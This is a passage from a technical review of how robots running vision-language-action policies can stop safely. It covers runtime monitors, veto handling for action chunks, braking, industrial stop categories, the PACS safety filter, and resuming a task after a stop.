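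Jang and colleagues had more success with a check outside the policy. A program generates the first chunk twice, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one, and holds the arm still if the two chunks are nearly the same. The check worked for five of the six policies, but with π0.5 it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let through 34% of episodes with the nonsense instruction "xxx". It runs only once, at the start of the task. Fine-tuning GR00T to hold still when it had no task prevented nearly all contact, but the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more, and it still moved every time an instruction named an absent object.

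In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies could stop tasks already under way. In simulation, they let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task and then gave control to a version trained to avoid it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in every episode when they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished and dropped the bottle they were holding. The researchers then trained a policy to hold still at every stage of the forbidden tasks, which cut completion after takeover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops. So a policy can learn to stop, at least for tasks its developers identified in advance as forbidden. However, every takeover began with a fresh chunk, so the test did not cover old actions waiting in a queue.

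Spoken commands work better when a separate program handles them. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm whose speech module triggers an emergency stop at the word "STOP" and keeps it active until someone says "OKAY". In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) run two copies of a model so that one can process speech while the other moves the robot. When a user says "Stop!", the standby copy breaks the other's action loop and sends a halt command. The stop succeeded in all 30 trials, but the paper does not report how long it took. The robot's spoken replies took 2.26 s on average, enough time for 113 actions at 50 Hz. The halt may well be quicker, since the model generates it before any words of the reply.

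### Watching the scene while the chunk runs

Only a monitor that runs alongside the policy can respond to a hand that appears after the policy releases a chunk. The monitor's veto belongs after the action queue, where it can block any command from any chunk.

After a veto, the control program has to keep blocking commands until something explicitly lifts the veto, because a chunk the model is still generating can refill the queue after the program empties it. Suppose the veto arrives 200 ms after the hand appears, and the model started generating a new chunk 20 ms before the veto. That chunk will refill the queue 100 ms after the veto.

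*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a stop of this kind on three tasks with π0.5. Without the stop, 83 of 180 runs with a deliberate fault left the region defined as safe. When the monitor's alarm set the motion command to zero and locked the joints, only 19 did. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. Task completion in the faulty runs fell only from 6.67% to 5.56%, since few of them would have succeeded anyway. The faults were in the robot's own behaviour, so this result is little evidence of how quickly the monitor would detect a person.

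### AutoIntervene: comparing the plan with past successes

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) introduces a monitor that hands control to a human operator when the policy's plan no longer resembles one that worked before. The monitor scores the camera images together with the proposed actions, because the same view can call for different movements. For example, a gripper beside a cup looks much the same just before a grasp and just after a release.

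The monitor compares the current situation with a memory made from the policy's training demonstrations. Each entry pairs a numerical summary of the images at one moment with the 40 actions that followed.

1. The program measures how similar the current images are to those in each entry. It uses the least similar of the three camera views, so that a good match in one view cannot hide a mismatch in another, and keeps the 16 best entries.
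2. For each arm, it measures the distance between the first 40 proposed actions and the 40 stored ones, scaled by how much each joint normally varies. It averages the distance over the three closest entries.
3. The arm with the larger average sets the action risk. The average image similarity of the same three entries is the visual support.
4. The program accepts the plan if visual support is high enough and action risk, averaged over the last five checks, is low enough. Two rejections in a row transfer control to the operator.

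While the policy is in control, the program searches only short stretches of up to 16 demonstrations, and these stretches can only move forwards. This stops the program from matching the current view to the wrong stage of the task.

Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by running the same scoring on six successful demonstrations per task that they had kept out of training. They chose the 5th percentile of visual support and the 95th percentile of action risk. Each score would therefore reject about 5% of moments in a run that was going well, so the program waits for a second rejection. Returning control to the policy requires better scores, at the 30th and 70th percentiles, so that control does not switch back and forth.

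Tang and Zhi used the operator's corrections to retrain the policy. Across seven real two-armed tasks, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds. When a person decided when to take over, average success reached 68.6%, and the operator spent more time per task (180 s, compared with 123 s).

Tang and Zhi tested the handover separately. In ten runs, they moved a box by 5 cm before the robot could open its lid, and in ten others they changed nothing. AutoIntervene caught all ten failures and never interrupted a normal run. LazyDAgger, an older method based on disagreement between the policy and the operator, caught 40% of the failures and interrupted 80% of the normal runs. When Tang and Zhi removed visual support from the scoring, AutoIntervene caught none.

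These results do not show that AutoIntervene could protect a person. With ten runs of each kind, the true miss rate or false-alarm rate could plausibly be one in four. A handover counted as valid up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is far too late to protect a hand in the arm's path. The program checks five times per second and needs two rejections, so up to 400 ms can pass before it acts, plus computing time. It also relies on an operator who is already holding the controls, so a robot working unattended would need to stop instead.

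### TRIP: a monitor that the agent writes for itself

Chen and colleagues introduce TRIP, a system in which the robot stops before the slow reasoning begins. An AI agent plans the task and calls a VLA policy as a tool. With each call, the agent writes a tripwire, a short Python program that runs while the policy moves the robot. The tripwire receives camera and depth images, the positions of the gripper and base, and its own notes from earlier checks. It can send short questions to a small vision-language model, for example to locate a person in the camera image, and then use the depth image to calculate how far away the person is.

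After each check, the tripwire returns either "false", in which case the policy continues, or a reason such as "person 0.6 m away, closing at 0.3 m/s". If it returns a reason, the program halts the policy at once, even in the middle of a chunk, and discards the remaining actions. Once the robot is holding still, the agent receives the reason, the notes and the latest images. The stop therefore waits only for the 0.24 s check, and the agent makes its 4.3 s decision while the arm is at rest. The agent may wait, move the robot out of the way or restart the policy. It can also rewrite the tripwire to suit its decision, for example to detect when the person leaves if it has decided to wait.

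The agent starts from a tripwire template that checks for people about every 0.8 s. The tripwire fires if a moving person comes within 0.6 m, or if someone within 1.5 m approaches faster than 0.3 m/s. Once a person has stood still for five seconds, the distance limit drops to 0.3 m so that the robot can work beside them. After firing, the tripwire fires again only if the person comes at least 0.15 m closer, which keeps it from firing at every check.

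To test TRIP, Chen and colleagues built RoboHD, a set of 168 simulated kitchen scenes. In each scene, an animated person gets in the robot's way, moves an object, changes something such as a fridge door, or works nearby. Any contact with the person counts as failure. They mainly compare TRIP with a turn-based agent that has the same tools, sets a duration for each policy call, and looks at the scene only between calls. The table gives results with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the strongest of the four policies tested. Safety is the share of scenes without contact, out of 150 that at least one method could solve with nobody present. Success covers all 168 scenes.

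| Monitor | Safety | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based agent, no tripwire | 61.3% | 31.0% |
| TRIP | 81.3% | 38.7% |
| TRIP, first tripwire kept throughout | 61.3% | 33.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still while a person is within 0.6 m | 86.0% | 16.1% |

TRIP halved the rate of contact and completed slightly more tasks. Its advantage came from rewriting the tripwire, since the agent's first version was no safer than having no tripwire. The fixed rule was the safest, mostly because the robot spent so much time standing still, and the robot completed less than half as many tasks as it did with TRIP. A team could combine the two by setting a short minimum distance that the agent cannot edit and using the agent's tripwire beyond that distance.

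When a language model writes the safety monitor, the protection also depends on which model is used, and a stronger model does not necessarily improve it. The main tests used GPT-6.1-sol. Safety was 73.8% with GPT-6 Astra, which Chen and colleagues describe as the state of the art and which costs about ten times as much to use. With Claude Opus 5.5, the robot touched the person in 17 of 40 scenes, compared with 9 for GPT-6.1-sol.

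The simulation pauses while the agent and the small vision-language model compute, so its safety figures leave out that delay. During a real 0.24 s check, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.38 m, more than half of the 0.6 m limit. The simulation does include the longer gaps between looks. In a 0.8 s gap, the same person covers 1.28 m.

The real-robot trials ran without pauses, so they are better evidence on timing. A single arm running π0.5 had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person blocked its path or temporarily took the object away. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, the turn-based agent in 5 and the policy alone in 1. Without interference, each method succeeded in 12 or 13 of 20 trials. Success required finishing the task without ever touching the person, so these counts are not enough to tell how many of TRIP's 15 failures with interference involved contact.

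### False alarms

A monitor that checks the scene four times per second makes 240 checks in a one-minute task. If 1% of them are false alarms, the chance of at least one unnecessary stop is 91%. Requiring two alarms in a row would lower that chance to about 2% if the errors were independent, but it delays every genuine veto by another check, which takes 12 actions, or 0.24 s. The errors are rarely independent, because a coat on a chair that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next.

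Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm makes it reset and start again. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) · q · (saving per detected failure)/(cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail and q is the share of failures that the monitor catches. For one policy, p was 0.137 and q was 0.879. Stopping a failed run early saved the equivalent of 0.09 resets, and a false alarm cost 1.24, so f* was about 1%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, even though the researchers had tuned it to 5% on other data. A perfect detector that caught every failure immediately could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%.

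Those figures count lost time but not injuries. Suppose that a hand gets in the way in 1% of runs, that the veto prevents 80% of the resulting contacts, and that a team considers one contact as bad as 1,000 resets. The same formula then gives f* = 6.5, so even a false alarm in every run would be worth accepting. A less disruptive response also helps. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had alarms trigger a short recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra penalty from the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13. A brief hold near people can therefore have a much more sensitive trigger than a full restart.

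Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore changes that do not affect the planned motion. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) projects the current chunk onto the camera image to find the corridor the arm is about to pass through. Its monitor predicts how the image inside this corridor should change as the robot moves, and fires only if an unexplained change persists over several frames. On 400 recorded windows from two real tasks, it distinguished lasting obstructions from clutter and brief disturbances better than simpler monitors.

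PATCH learns to tolerate brief disturbances, including a hand that enters the work area and leaves again. Ignoring the hand is reasonable if the aim is to finish the task, since it will soon be gone, but a monitor meant to protect people has to treat it as a reason to stop.

### Missed hazards

A monitor can recognise every hazard and still warn too late to help. In the earlier example of a hand 200 mm ahead of the tool, the 0.24 s checks were too late in 85% of cases. Accuracy scores don't measure whether a warning arrives in time, so Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, sort warnings into actionable, too early, too late and missed. They tested three vision-language models on recordings from mobile robots and found that the model that best classified the current situation did not always give the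 most useful warnings.

Gaps in coverage cause other misses. Chen and colleagues added two rear-facing cameras to the simulated robot because its policies receive only forward and wrist views. TRIP also has a gap at the start of each task, because until the agent writes its first tripwire, a default one fires only when the policy call ends or after eight seconds, and does not check for people. A fixed proximity rule active from the first action would close this gap.

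### When the monitor crashes or times out

If the control program lets the robot continue when the monitor sends no signal, a monitor crash removes the protection without any visible sign. TRIP avoids this by stopping the robot whenever a tripwire raises an error, returns an unreadable result or exceeds its time limit. One of the agent's own tripwires added a similar rule, treating two unreadable answers in a row from the vision-language model as if a person were near the arm.

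The weak point is the 4 s time limit on each check. This limit is harmless in a simulation that pauses during the check, but a real 50 Hz robot could execute 200 actions before a stalled check times out.

A safer design gives every clearance an expiry time. The monitor stamps each "clear" message with the image's capture time, and the control loop sends an action only if the newest cleared image is recent enough. If checks run back to back and take 0.24 s each, that image is normally 0.24 to 0.48 s old, so a limit of 0.6 s leaves some room for jitter. If the monitor crashes, the robot runs at most 30 actions after the last cleared image was taken, only six more than the worst case with a working monitor. The control loop has to test the image's age itself, at every 20 ms step, so that the test keeps running after a monitor crash.

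The expiry time also catches a camera that stops sending images, but not one that keeps resending an old image with new time stamps. *ActFovea* targets such replayed images, among other faults. Separate hardware reduces the risk of losing the policy and the monitor together. On the real robot, TRIP ran its vision-language model on a second graphics card, but the tripwires used the same two cameras as the policy, so a blocked lens could have blinded both.

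When a clearance expires, the control loop should respond as it would to a veto, by blocking the queue and bringing the arm to a controlled stop. The block should stay in place after the monitor restarts, because the first new "clear" message shows only that the monitor is working again, and the queued actions may no longer fit the scene.

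## Stopping the arm in the middle of a chunk

After a veto or an expired clearance, the control program can stop the arm in five steps.

1. Block new commands, so that no further action from the policy reaches the controller.
2. Empty the action queue, after copying the next few positions for the arm to brake along.
3. Invalidate any chunk that the model is still computing. With real-time chunking, also delete the copy of the old chunk that would guide the next one.
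4. Brake until the arm is at rest.
5. Hold that position, and keep the gripper as it is, until something explicitly lifts the veto.

The first three steps only change values in memory, so the program can finish them within the control period in which the veto arrives. The block comes first so that a late chunk cannot refill the queue. The hold can last as long as a slow decision takes, as it does in Chen and colleagues' TRIP system.

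### A chunk that arrives after the veto

When a veto occurs, an asynchronous robot may have requested a chunk that has not yet arrived. In the LeRobot guide *async inference*, a separate thread fetches new chunks and merges them into the queue for as long as the client runs. In the simplified code in *Smooth ACT policies on the SO101 arm*, the control thread switches to a waiting chunk as soon as that chunk contains an action for the current time step. It would switch to a chunk requested just before a veto, because that chunk's actions cover most of the following second.

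In the example of the hand beside the cup, such a chunk arrives 100 ms after the veto. An arm that was moving at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² is still moving at 0.3 m/s by then. If the chunk gets through, the arm can speed up again towards the cup. If the chunk is blocked but still enters the queue, the robot will follow a plan from before the stop when someone lifts the veto, perhaps a minute later. That plan starts from a position the arm may never have reached.

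Numbering the chunks prevents both failures, as long as a veto changes the number. The control program keeps a counter, called the epoch, and attaches its current value to every request. A veto raises the epoch by one. When a chunk comes back, the program discards it if its number differs from the current epoch.

```
on veto:
    lock:
        if not blocked: brake.start(next positions in queue)
        blocked = true
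        epoch = epoch + 1
        queue.clear()
        old_chunk = none

to request a chunk:
    lock:
        if blocked: return
        tag = epoch
        guide = old_chunk
    send image, guide and tag to the model

when a chunk arrives with its tag:
    lock:
        if blocked or tag != epoch: discard chunk
        else: merge chunk into queue; old_chunk = chunk

every 20 ms:
    lock:
        if blocked: send brake.next_position()
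        else: send queue.next_action()
```

Suppose the epoch is 7 when the model starts computing a chunk, and the veto then raises it to 8. The chunk returns with the number 7, and the program discards it however late it arrives. Testing "blocked" alone would catch this chunk, but not one that a network fault delays until after someone has lifted the veto. The lock lets only one thread at a time change the queue or the epoch. Without it, the receiving thread could find that the numbers match, be paused while the veto empties the queue, and then add the old chunk.

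Ordinary sequence numbers are not enough to reject the chunk in the example. It arrives once, in order, and is the newest chunk the robot has, so a program that only looks for the latest message would accept it. *Distributed Real-Time Chunking (DRTC)*, by the developer jackvial (2026), proposed an extension of LeRobot that tolerates lost, duplicated and re-ordered messages, but this chunk has none of those problems.

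The epoch also doesn't catch a chunk that is late when there has been no veto, so a robot near people needs a time limit as well as the epoch test. *Physical AI* describes such a limit, called a "validity lease". Once the lease expires, the program withholds the chunk unless a new check confirms it.

### Why cutting off commands does not stop the arm

Steps 1 to 3 leave the controller without new instructions, and its response depends on its design. A position-controlled arm continues to its last target. If it is moving at 0.5 m/s and trails that target by 50 ms, it still has 25 mm to go. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 5 m/s², two and a half times the braking assumed in the example, so the arm may overshoot or trigger its own protective stop.

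Some controllers deliberately keep the arm moving when commands stop. Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the guide to the control software for the company's arms, describes an interface that expects a command every millisecond. The controller treats missing commands as lost packets and extrapolates, assuming constant acceleration or constant torque. It ends the control loop only after 20 missing packets in a row. In those 20 ms, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s² would travel about 10 mm and reach 0.54 m/s.

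Repeating the arm's current position is the opposite mistake, because it demands too sudden a stop. A joint turning at 1 rad/s would have to stop within one millisecond, a deceleration of 1,000 rad/s². Franka's controller calculates the deceleration from successive commands and reports a discontinuity error if it exceeds the controller's limits. By default, a rate limiter in the software reduces such jumps before they reach the controller, but Franka Robotics warns that limiting a signal that isn't smooth can itself make the robot unstable.

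The control program therefore has to send a braking motion. A simple one follows the positions that the policy had already planned, but at a falling speed. If the arm needs a time T to stop, then t seconds after the veto the program sends the position that the plan had scheduled for

σ(t) = t − t²/(2T)

seconds after the veto. At first σ grows as fast as real time, and at t = T it stops growing. For the example arm, T = 0.5/2 = 250 ms, and σ ends at 125 ms. The arm uses up 6.25 actions' worth of path while it brakes, so the program needs to copy seven positions before it empties the queue. With the veto 200 ms after the hand appears, only five of the 25 scheduled actions are left. The other two can come from the end of the chunk, which the next chunk would normally have replaced.

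### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Industrial robots also have built-in stops, which engineers classify by what happens to the motor power. The definitions are in clause 9.2.2 of IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016) is the sixth edition, which the commission amended in 2021. A collection of the standard's parts that IEC (2026) published in July still contains the amended version. A draft revision, *Draft BS IEC 60204-1 Safety of machinery* (2025), went out for comment in November 2025.

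| Category | Motor power | Movement during the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Uncontrolled |
| 1 | On until the robot is at rest, then off | Controlled |
| 2 | On throughout | Controlled |

According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and *Glossary*, each joint of the company's arms brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along the path until it is at rest. Some machines have no such brakes and coast when the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone until the coasting ends.

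The designer chooses the stop category based on a risk assessment (Schneider Electric, *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*). On ABB's robots, the inputs for protective and emergency stops can trigger category 0 or category 1 (*Robot stopping functions*). ABB's IRC5 controller defaults to category 1, in which the motors brake the arm and the drives lose power after about a second (*Protective stop and emergency stop*).

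The five steps for stopping a chunk behave like a category 2 stop, since the arm brakes under power and then holds. This suits a veto that may turn out to be a false alarm, because the robot can resume quickly. But ordinary control software may fail, and a powered arm can start moving again. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an industrial version called the monitored standstill in its technical manual. The power stays on while sensors monitor the area, and any movement inside it triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop.

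A robot with a VLA policy can use the same kind of backup. The software brakes the arm first, and separate safety hardware checks that the speed falls as planned. The example arm should stop within 250 ms of the veto. If it is still moving at 300 ms, the hardware triggers a category 1 or category 0 stop.

### Keeping a verified stop ready at all times

Braking after a veto works only if the arm still has room to stop. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) introduced path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which slows the arm early enough to always leave that room. PACS runs between the policy and the motors and works with any policy that predicts chunks.

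1. The policy predicts a chunk in which each action is a small change in the joint angles. The program adds these changes one after another to the current angles, which gives a list of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest trajectory through the waypoints that respects the arm's limits. On a Franka arm, the limits were 1.25 to 2 rad/s for speed, 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The planning takes about 5 ms.
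3. A thousand times per second, the program measures where people and objects are. It then builds a test trajectory consisting of the next short piece of the planned motion followed by a complete stop along the same path.
4. A reachability check tests this trajectory. The program computes all the space that the arm could occupy, allowing for tracking errors, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time. The trajectory passes if the two never overlap, or if the arm would be moving too gently to do harm wherever they do.
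5. If the trajectory passes, the arm carries out the next piece of planned motion, and the program stores the new stop. If it fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed. When a later check succeeds, the arm can speed up again along the path.

The robot starts at rest in a safe position and takes a step only if a verified stop exists from the end of that step. It therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as the assumptions behind the check hold.

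The arm slows gradually because a faster arm needs more time to stop. With the limits above, a joint turning at 2 rad/s takes 225 ms to stop, and a person's hand moving at 2 m/s could cover 45 cm in that time. At 0.5 rad/s, the joint stops in 75 ms, and the hand could cover 15 cm. When any contact is unacceptable, the arm can therefore keep moving slowly at a distance from a person where full speed would fail the check.

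In the tests on a real arm, the robot ran six 33 ms actions from each chunk, so the filter made about 200 checks before the next chunk arrived. Each check took 0.20 ms on average.

### Why swerving confused the policy

Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a control barrier function, a common type of safety filter that can change the arm's direction as well as its speed. An engineer defines a function b(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to a hand minus a buffer. For a robot whose state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, the filter picks the command u closest to the policy's command that satisfies

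L_f b(x) + L_G b(x)·u ≥ −κ(b(x))

The left side is the rate at which b changes, with one part from the robot's own dynamics and one from the command. The function κ is zero at zero and increases with b. The margin b may therefore shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. According to *Physical AI*, the guarantee requires a safe starting state, a correct model of the robot, consistent timing, and a command the robot can carry out at every moment.

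Suppose the tool is 200 mm from a hand, the buffer is 100 mm and κ(b) = 2b per second. The tool may then approach the hand at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the policy moves the tool at 0.5 m/s, at 45 degrees to the line towards the hand, it approaches at 0.35 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged, which turns the path by about 16 degrees. If the hand also moves towards the tool at 0.5 m/s, the tool has to back away at 0.3 m/s.

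Both responses protect the hand, but they move the arm to positions that the demonstrations may not cover, where the policy's errors tend to grow. PACS delays the arm but keeps it on a path that the policy generated.

The simulated tests used a diffusion policy, which produces chunks by refining noise, much as π0 does. The policy had to lift a cube, move a can and fit a square nut over a peg while a ball moved around the table. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts.

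| Control method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Joint-angle trajectory, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Braking did not measurably reduce success, since PACS did as well as the same trajectory with the filter off. But this policy predicted gripper positions, and success fell from 91% to 70%, mostly on the nut task, when these were converted to joint angles for the filter. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop to small inaccuracies in the conversion. The conversion may not explain the whole loss, because the original controller also ran eight 50 ms actions per chunk, while the other methods ran two 100 ms actions. A team whose policy predicts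 gripper positions should measure this loss before adding the filter.

Planning through the whole chunk mattered too. A version of PACS that planned a separate movement for each action averaged only 41% without contact and 44% with gentle contact.

The real-robot tests used policies trained directly on joint angles. A Franka arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones. The arm also took blocks from a person's hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each condition had 30 attempts.

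| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Share of time unsafe, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

There were no violations with PACS, while every attempt without it had at least one. A violation means that the space the arm could occupy overlapped with the space the person could reach while the arm had too much energy, whether or not anyone was hurt. The filter is designed to prevent this condition, so the lack of violations shows that it ran correctly and in time, but is not independent evidence that the assumed speeds and sensor errors were right.

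In the sorting task, the control barrier function succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 80% for PACS. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 30 attempts per method. Recorded paths show the barrier function pushing the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations. The policy often failed to recover from this, and usually needed a few seconds when it did.

With nobody present, PACS also finished the sorting task sooner than the standard setup (21.7 s compared with 25.2 s), because its planner runs the arm as fast as the limits allow. The tool moved 13% faster on average. At the same deceleration, that makes the braking distance about 28% longer. An engineer can lower the limits to bring the speed and braking distance back down.

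Swerving can be better than stopping when the obstacle will not move. PACS would stop in front of a bottle and wait indefinitely, and Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that filtering each action separately makes the motion jittery, so it applies a barrier function to the whole chunk. In a single demonstration task, the arm's planned path to a plate ran into a fragile bottle, but the arm went around the bottle and completed the task.

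Swerving early also makes the correction gentler. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared two filters on a learned policy with a fixed obstacle. A barrier based on distance began to act about 0.1 s before the closest approach. One based on reachability, which accounts for where the policy is heading, began 0.9 to 2.1 s before it and produced less jerk. There were no collisions with either filter. PACS's competitor may therefore have performed poorly more because it made late, sharp corrections near moving people than because of a general weakness in barrier functions.

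### What the filter has to know

PACS can only protect people its sensors locate. The check assumes the measured positions and the arm's tracking of its commands are each accurate to within a known error. It also assumes the sensor delay is known and nobody moves or accelerates faster than a set limit. If a cupboard door hides a hand from the sensors, the check can pass even though the hand is in the arm's path.

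The policy also has to work when the arm is behind schedule. Römer and colleagues gave their real-robot policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that a slow or motionless arm would not produce unfamiliar inputs. π0 takes the same kinds of input. With real-time chunking, slowing the arm makes the frozen prefix wrong, just as stopping it does. A robot that combines real-time chunking with PACS would have to track the arm's progress along the path instead of counting control periods. Römer and colleagues did not test this combination.

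The filter cannot detect from geometry that a cup contains hot coffee or that a hand is between the gripper and the table. A vision-language model can supply this information, and its slowness matters less because such facts usually stay true for several seconds. The simplest way to connect the two is to treat a semantic veto from the model as a failed check, so that the arm executes its stored stop. The model could also change the filter's constraint, for example by adding a forbidden region or lowering the limit on the arm's energy at contact.

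The energy limits vary widely with context. Römer and colleagues used 0.265 J for contact with a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 J for a trapped hand, and 0.001 J near the eye. If the moving parts behave like a mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 m/s. A monitor that recognises a hand resting on the table can switch the filter from the free-hand limit to the trapped-hand limit.

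After a sudden switch to a stricter limit, however, the stored stop may violate the new limit, because the program verified that stop under the old one. The guarantee does not apply again until the arm has slowed enough to meet the new limit. If the monitor's output is uncertain, it is safer to start with the strict limit and relax it later.

### When stopping is the hazard

Holding still is the wrong response if the arm has pinned a hand against the table. A position controller acts like a spring between the arm and its target. One of Franka Robotics' code examples uses a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. At that stiffness, a target 20 mm beyond the hand makes the arm press with 40 N for as long as the hold lasts. The PACS constraint would not detect this, because it limits kinetic energy and a motionless arm has none. OSHA's manual distinguishes a brief blow from contact that traps a body part, and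 calls for separate force and pressure limits for each.

The program should first move the target to the arm's measured position, which removes most of the spring force. It then needs to free the hand, either by backing the arm slowly along the path it just followed or by letting the person push the arm away. Franka's software has a mode suitable for pushing the arm by hand, in which the motors only compensate for gravity. Both options need motor power, which a category 0 stop removes. That stop can leave the hand under a locked arm, so a robot that can trap someone also needs a way to release them without power.

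When an arm carrying a cup of hot liquid brakes at a deceleration a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 2 m/s², the angle is 11.5 degrees, and in a cup 80 mm wide the liquid rises about 8 mm at the front edge. Sloshing can roughly double the rise. Braking at 1 m/s² halves the rise, but it lengthens the stopping distance from 63 to 125 mm when the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s, which may be too far if someone's hand is in the way. The program therefore has to carry the cup more slowly even before anyone appears. At 0.35 m/s, the arm can brake at 1 m/s² and still stop within 63 mm.

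If the robot is pouring when the veto arrives, a hold keeps the cup tilted. At 30 ml per second, about 130 ml would pour out during the 4.3 s that TRIP's agent takes to decide. The arm should stop travelling while the wrist turns the cup upright, then hold. To do this, the program needs to know what the gripper is carrying, which a monitor can establish when the robot picks up the cup.

Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid fall, and a walking one usually has to take another step before it can stop. In the simplest model of walking, the foot must land a distance v·√(h/g) ahead of the body's centre of mass to stop the robot, where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For 0.5 m/s and 0.9 m, this distance is 15 cm. A veto should block the arm's chunk but leave the balance controller running until the robot stands on both feet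 or has lowered itself to the ground. If the policy's chunks also move the legs, a separate balance controller must be ready to take over.

That controller must take over while it can still prevent a fall. *Physical AI* mentions a method for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor of limited strength keeps upright. The method computes in advance which states the pendulum can recover from, then uses a reachability check during operation to verify that switching controllers will work.

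Standing still can also leave a robot in the way of something that cannot stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s in a corridor where an obstacle as wide as the corridor approaches at 3 m/s. The robot can neither wait in the corridor nor outrun the obstacle, so its backup is to retreat into a side pocket. Two of the three filters compared kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached its goal. The third, gatekeeper, let the robot leave after the obstacle had passed, once the filter had verified that the robot could still retreat later.

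A robot that meets several of these situations needs more than one fallback. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several fallback behaviours in parallel and keeps those whose predicted paths satisfy the safety constraints. The filter then selects the fallback that leaves the widest choice of commands and changes the robot's original command as little as possible. The computation takes milliseconds on average, and the paper runs it on a wheeled robot among pedestrians. For an arm, the library could include braking along the path, backing away and turning a cup upright. Nobody has yet shown this for a VLA policy, and simulating a spill or a trapped hand accurately enough would be much harder than predicting the path of a wheeled robot.

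## Replacing the rest of the chunk and resuming the task

After a veto, the control program can continue the task by running the old chunk more slowly, computing a new chunk while the arm keeps moving, or stopping the arm and then computing a new chunk.

| Response | When it is suitable | Old actions the new chunk may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the old chunk more slowly | The path is still right but the timing is wrong, for example because someone is about to cross it | Those the arm will run while the model computes, re-timed to the lower speed |
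| Replan while moving | An object has moved and nobody is near the path | Only those the arm will run while the model computes |
| Stop, then compute a fresh chunk | A person is in the path, or the program cannot tell what has changed | None |

Slowing down keeps the robot on a path that the policy chose, as PACS does for arms. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to vehicles by leaving the planned steering alone and letting the safety filter change only the acceleration. But a slowed chunk takes longer to finish, so its later actions rely on an older image. In the example of the hand beside the cup, fifteen actions are in the queue, and the image they were computed from is already 320 ms old. The image is 620 ms old when the arm finishes them at full speed, and 920 ms old at half speed. The robot therefore still needs a new chunk, and real-time chunking (RTC) needs the right frozen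 prefix to generate it. An arm at half speed covers only three actions' worth of path in the 120 ms that the model takes, so the prefix should contain six positions spaced half as far apart instead of the next six actions.

Replanning at full speed commits the arm to another six actions of the old plan, which last 120 ms and cover 60 mm at 0.5 m/s, so it is only suitable if the monitor would accept that motion. The new chunk has to start from those six actions, but nothing after them should pull it towards the old plan. With RTC, this means setting the mask to zero after the prefix. Other smoothing methods also have to stop steering towards the old plan at that point. *SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) steers the first 20 actions of each new chunk towards the unused end of the old one. On simulated tasks, this cut jerk at the joins by 28% without lowering π0.5's success rate, but after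 a veto it would lead the arm back towards the hazard.

Stopping the arm takes more time. The example arm needs 250 ms to brake, and the model then needs 120 ms to compute a chunk, so the arm stands still for at least 120 ms, and usually much longer, until the monitor's conditions for resuming are met. But the arm runs no actions while the model computes, so the new chunk has no committed actions to freeze, and the policy can plan from the current image alone.

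### Starting the model when something changes

A robot that replans while moving can respond sooner if a change in the scene triggers a new run of the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, call this event-triggered inference. A small network compares the current camera image with the one the policy last used and predicts how much the right actions have changed since then. It learns this from demonstrations, without event labels.

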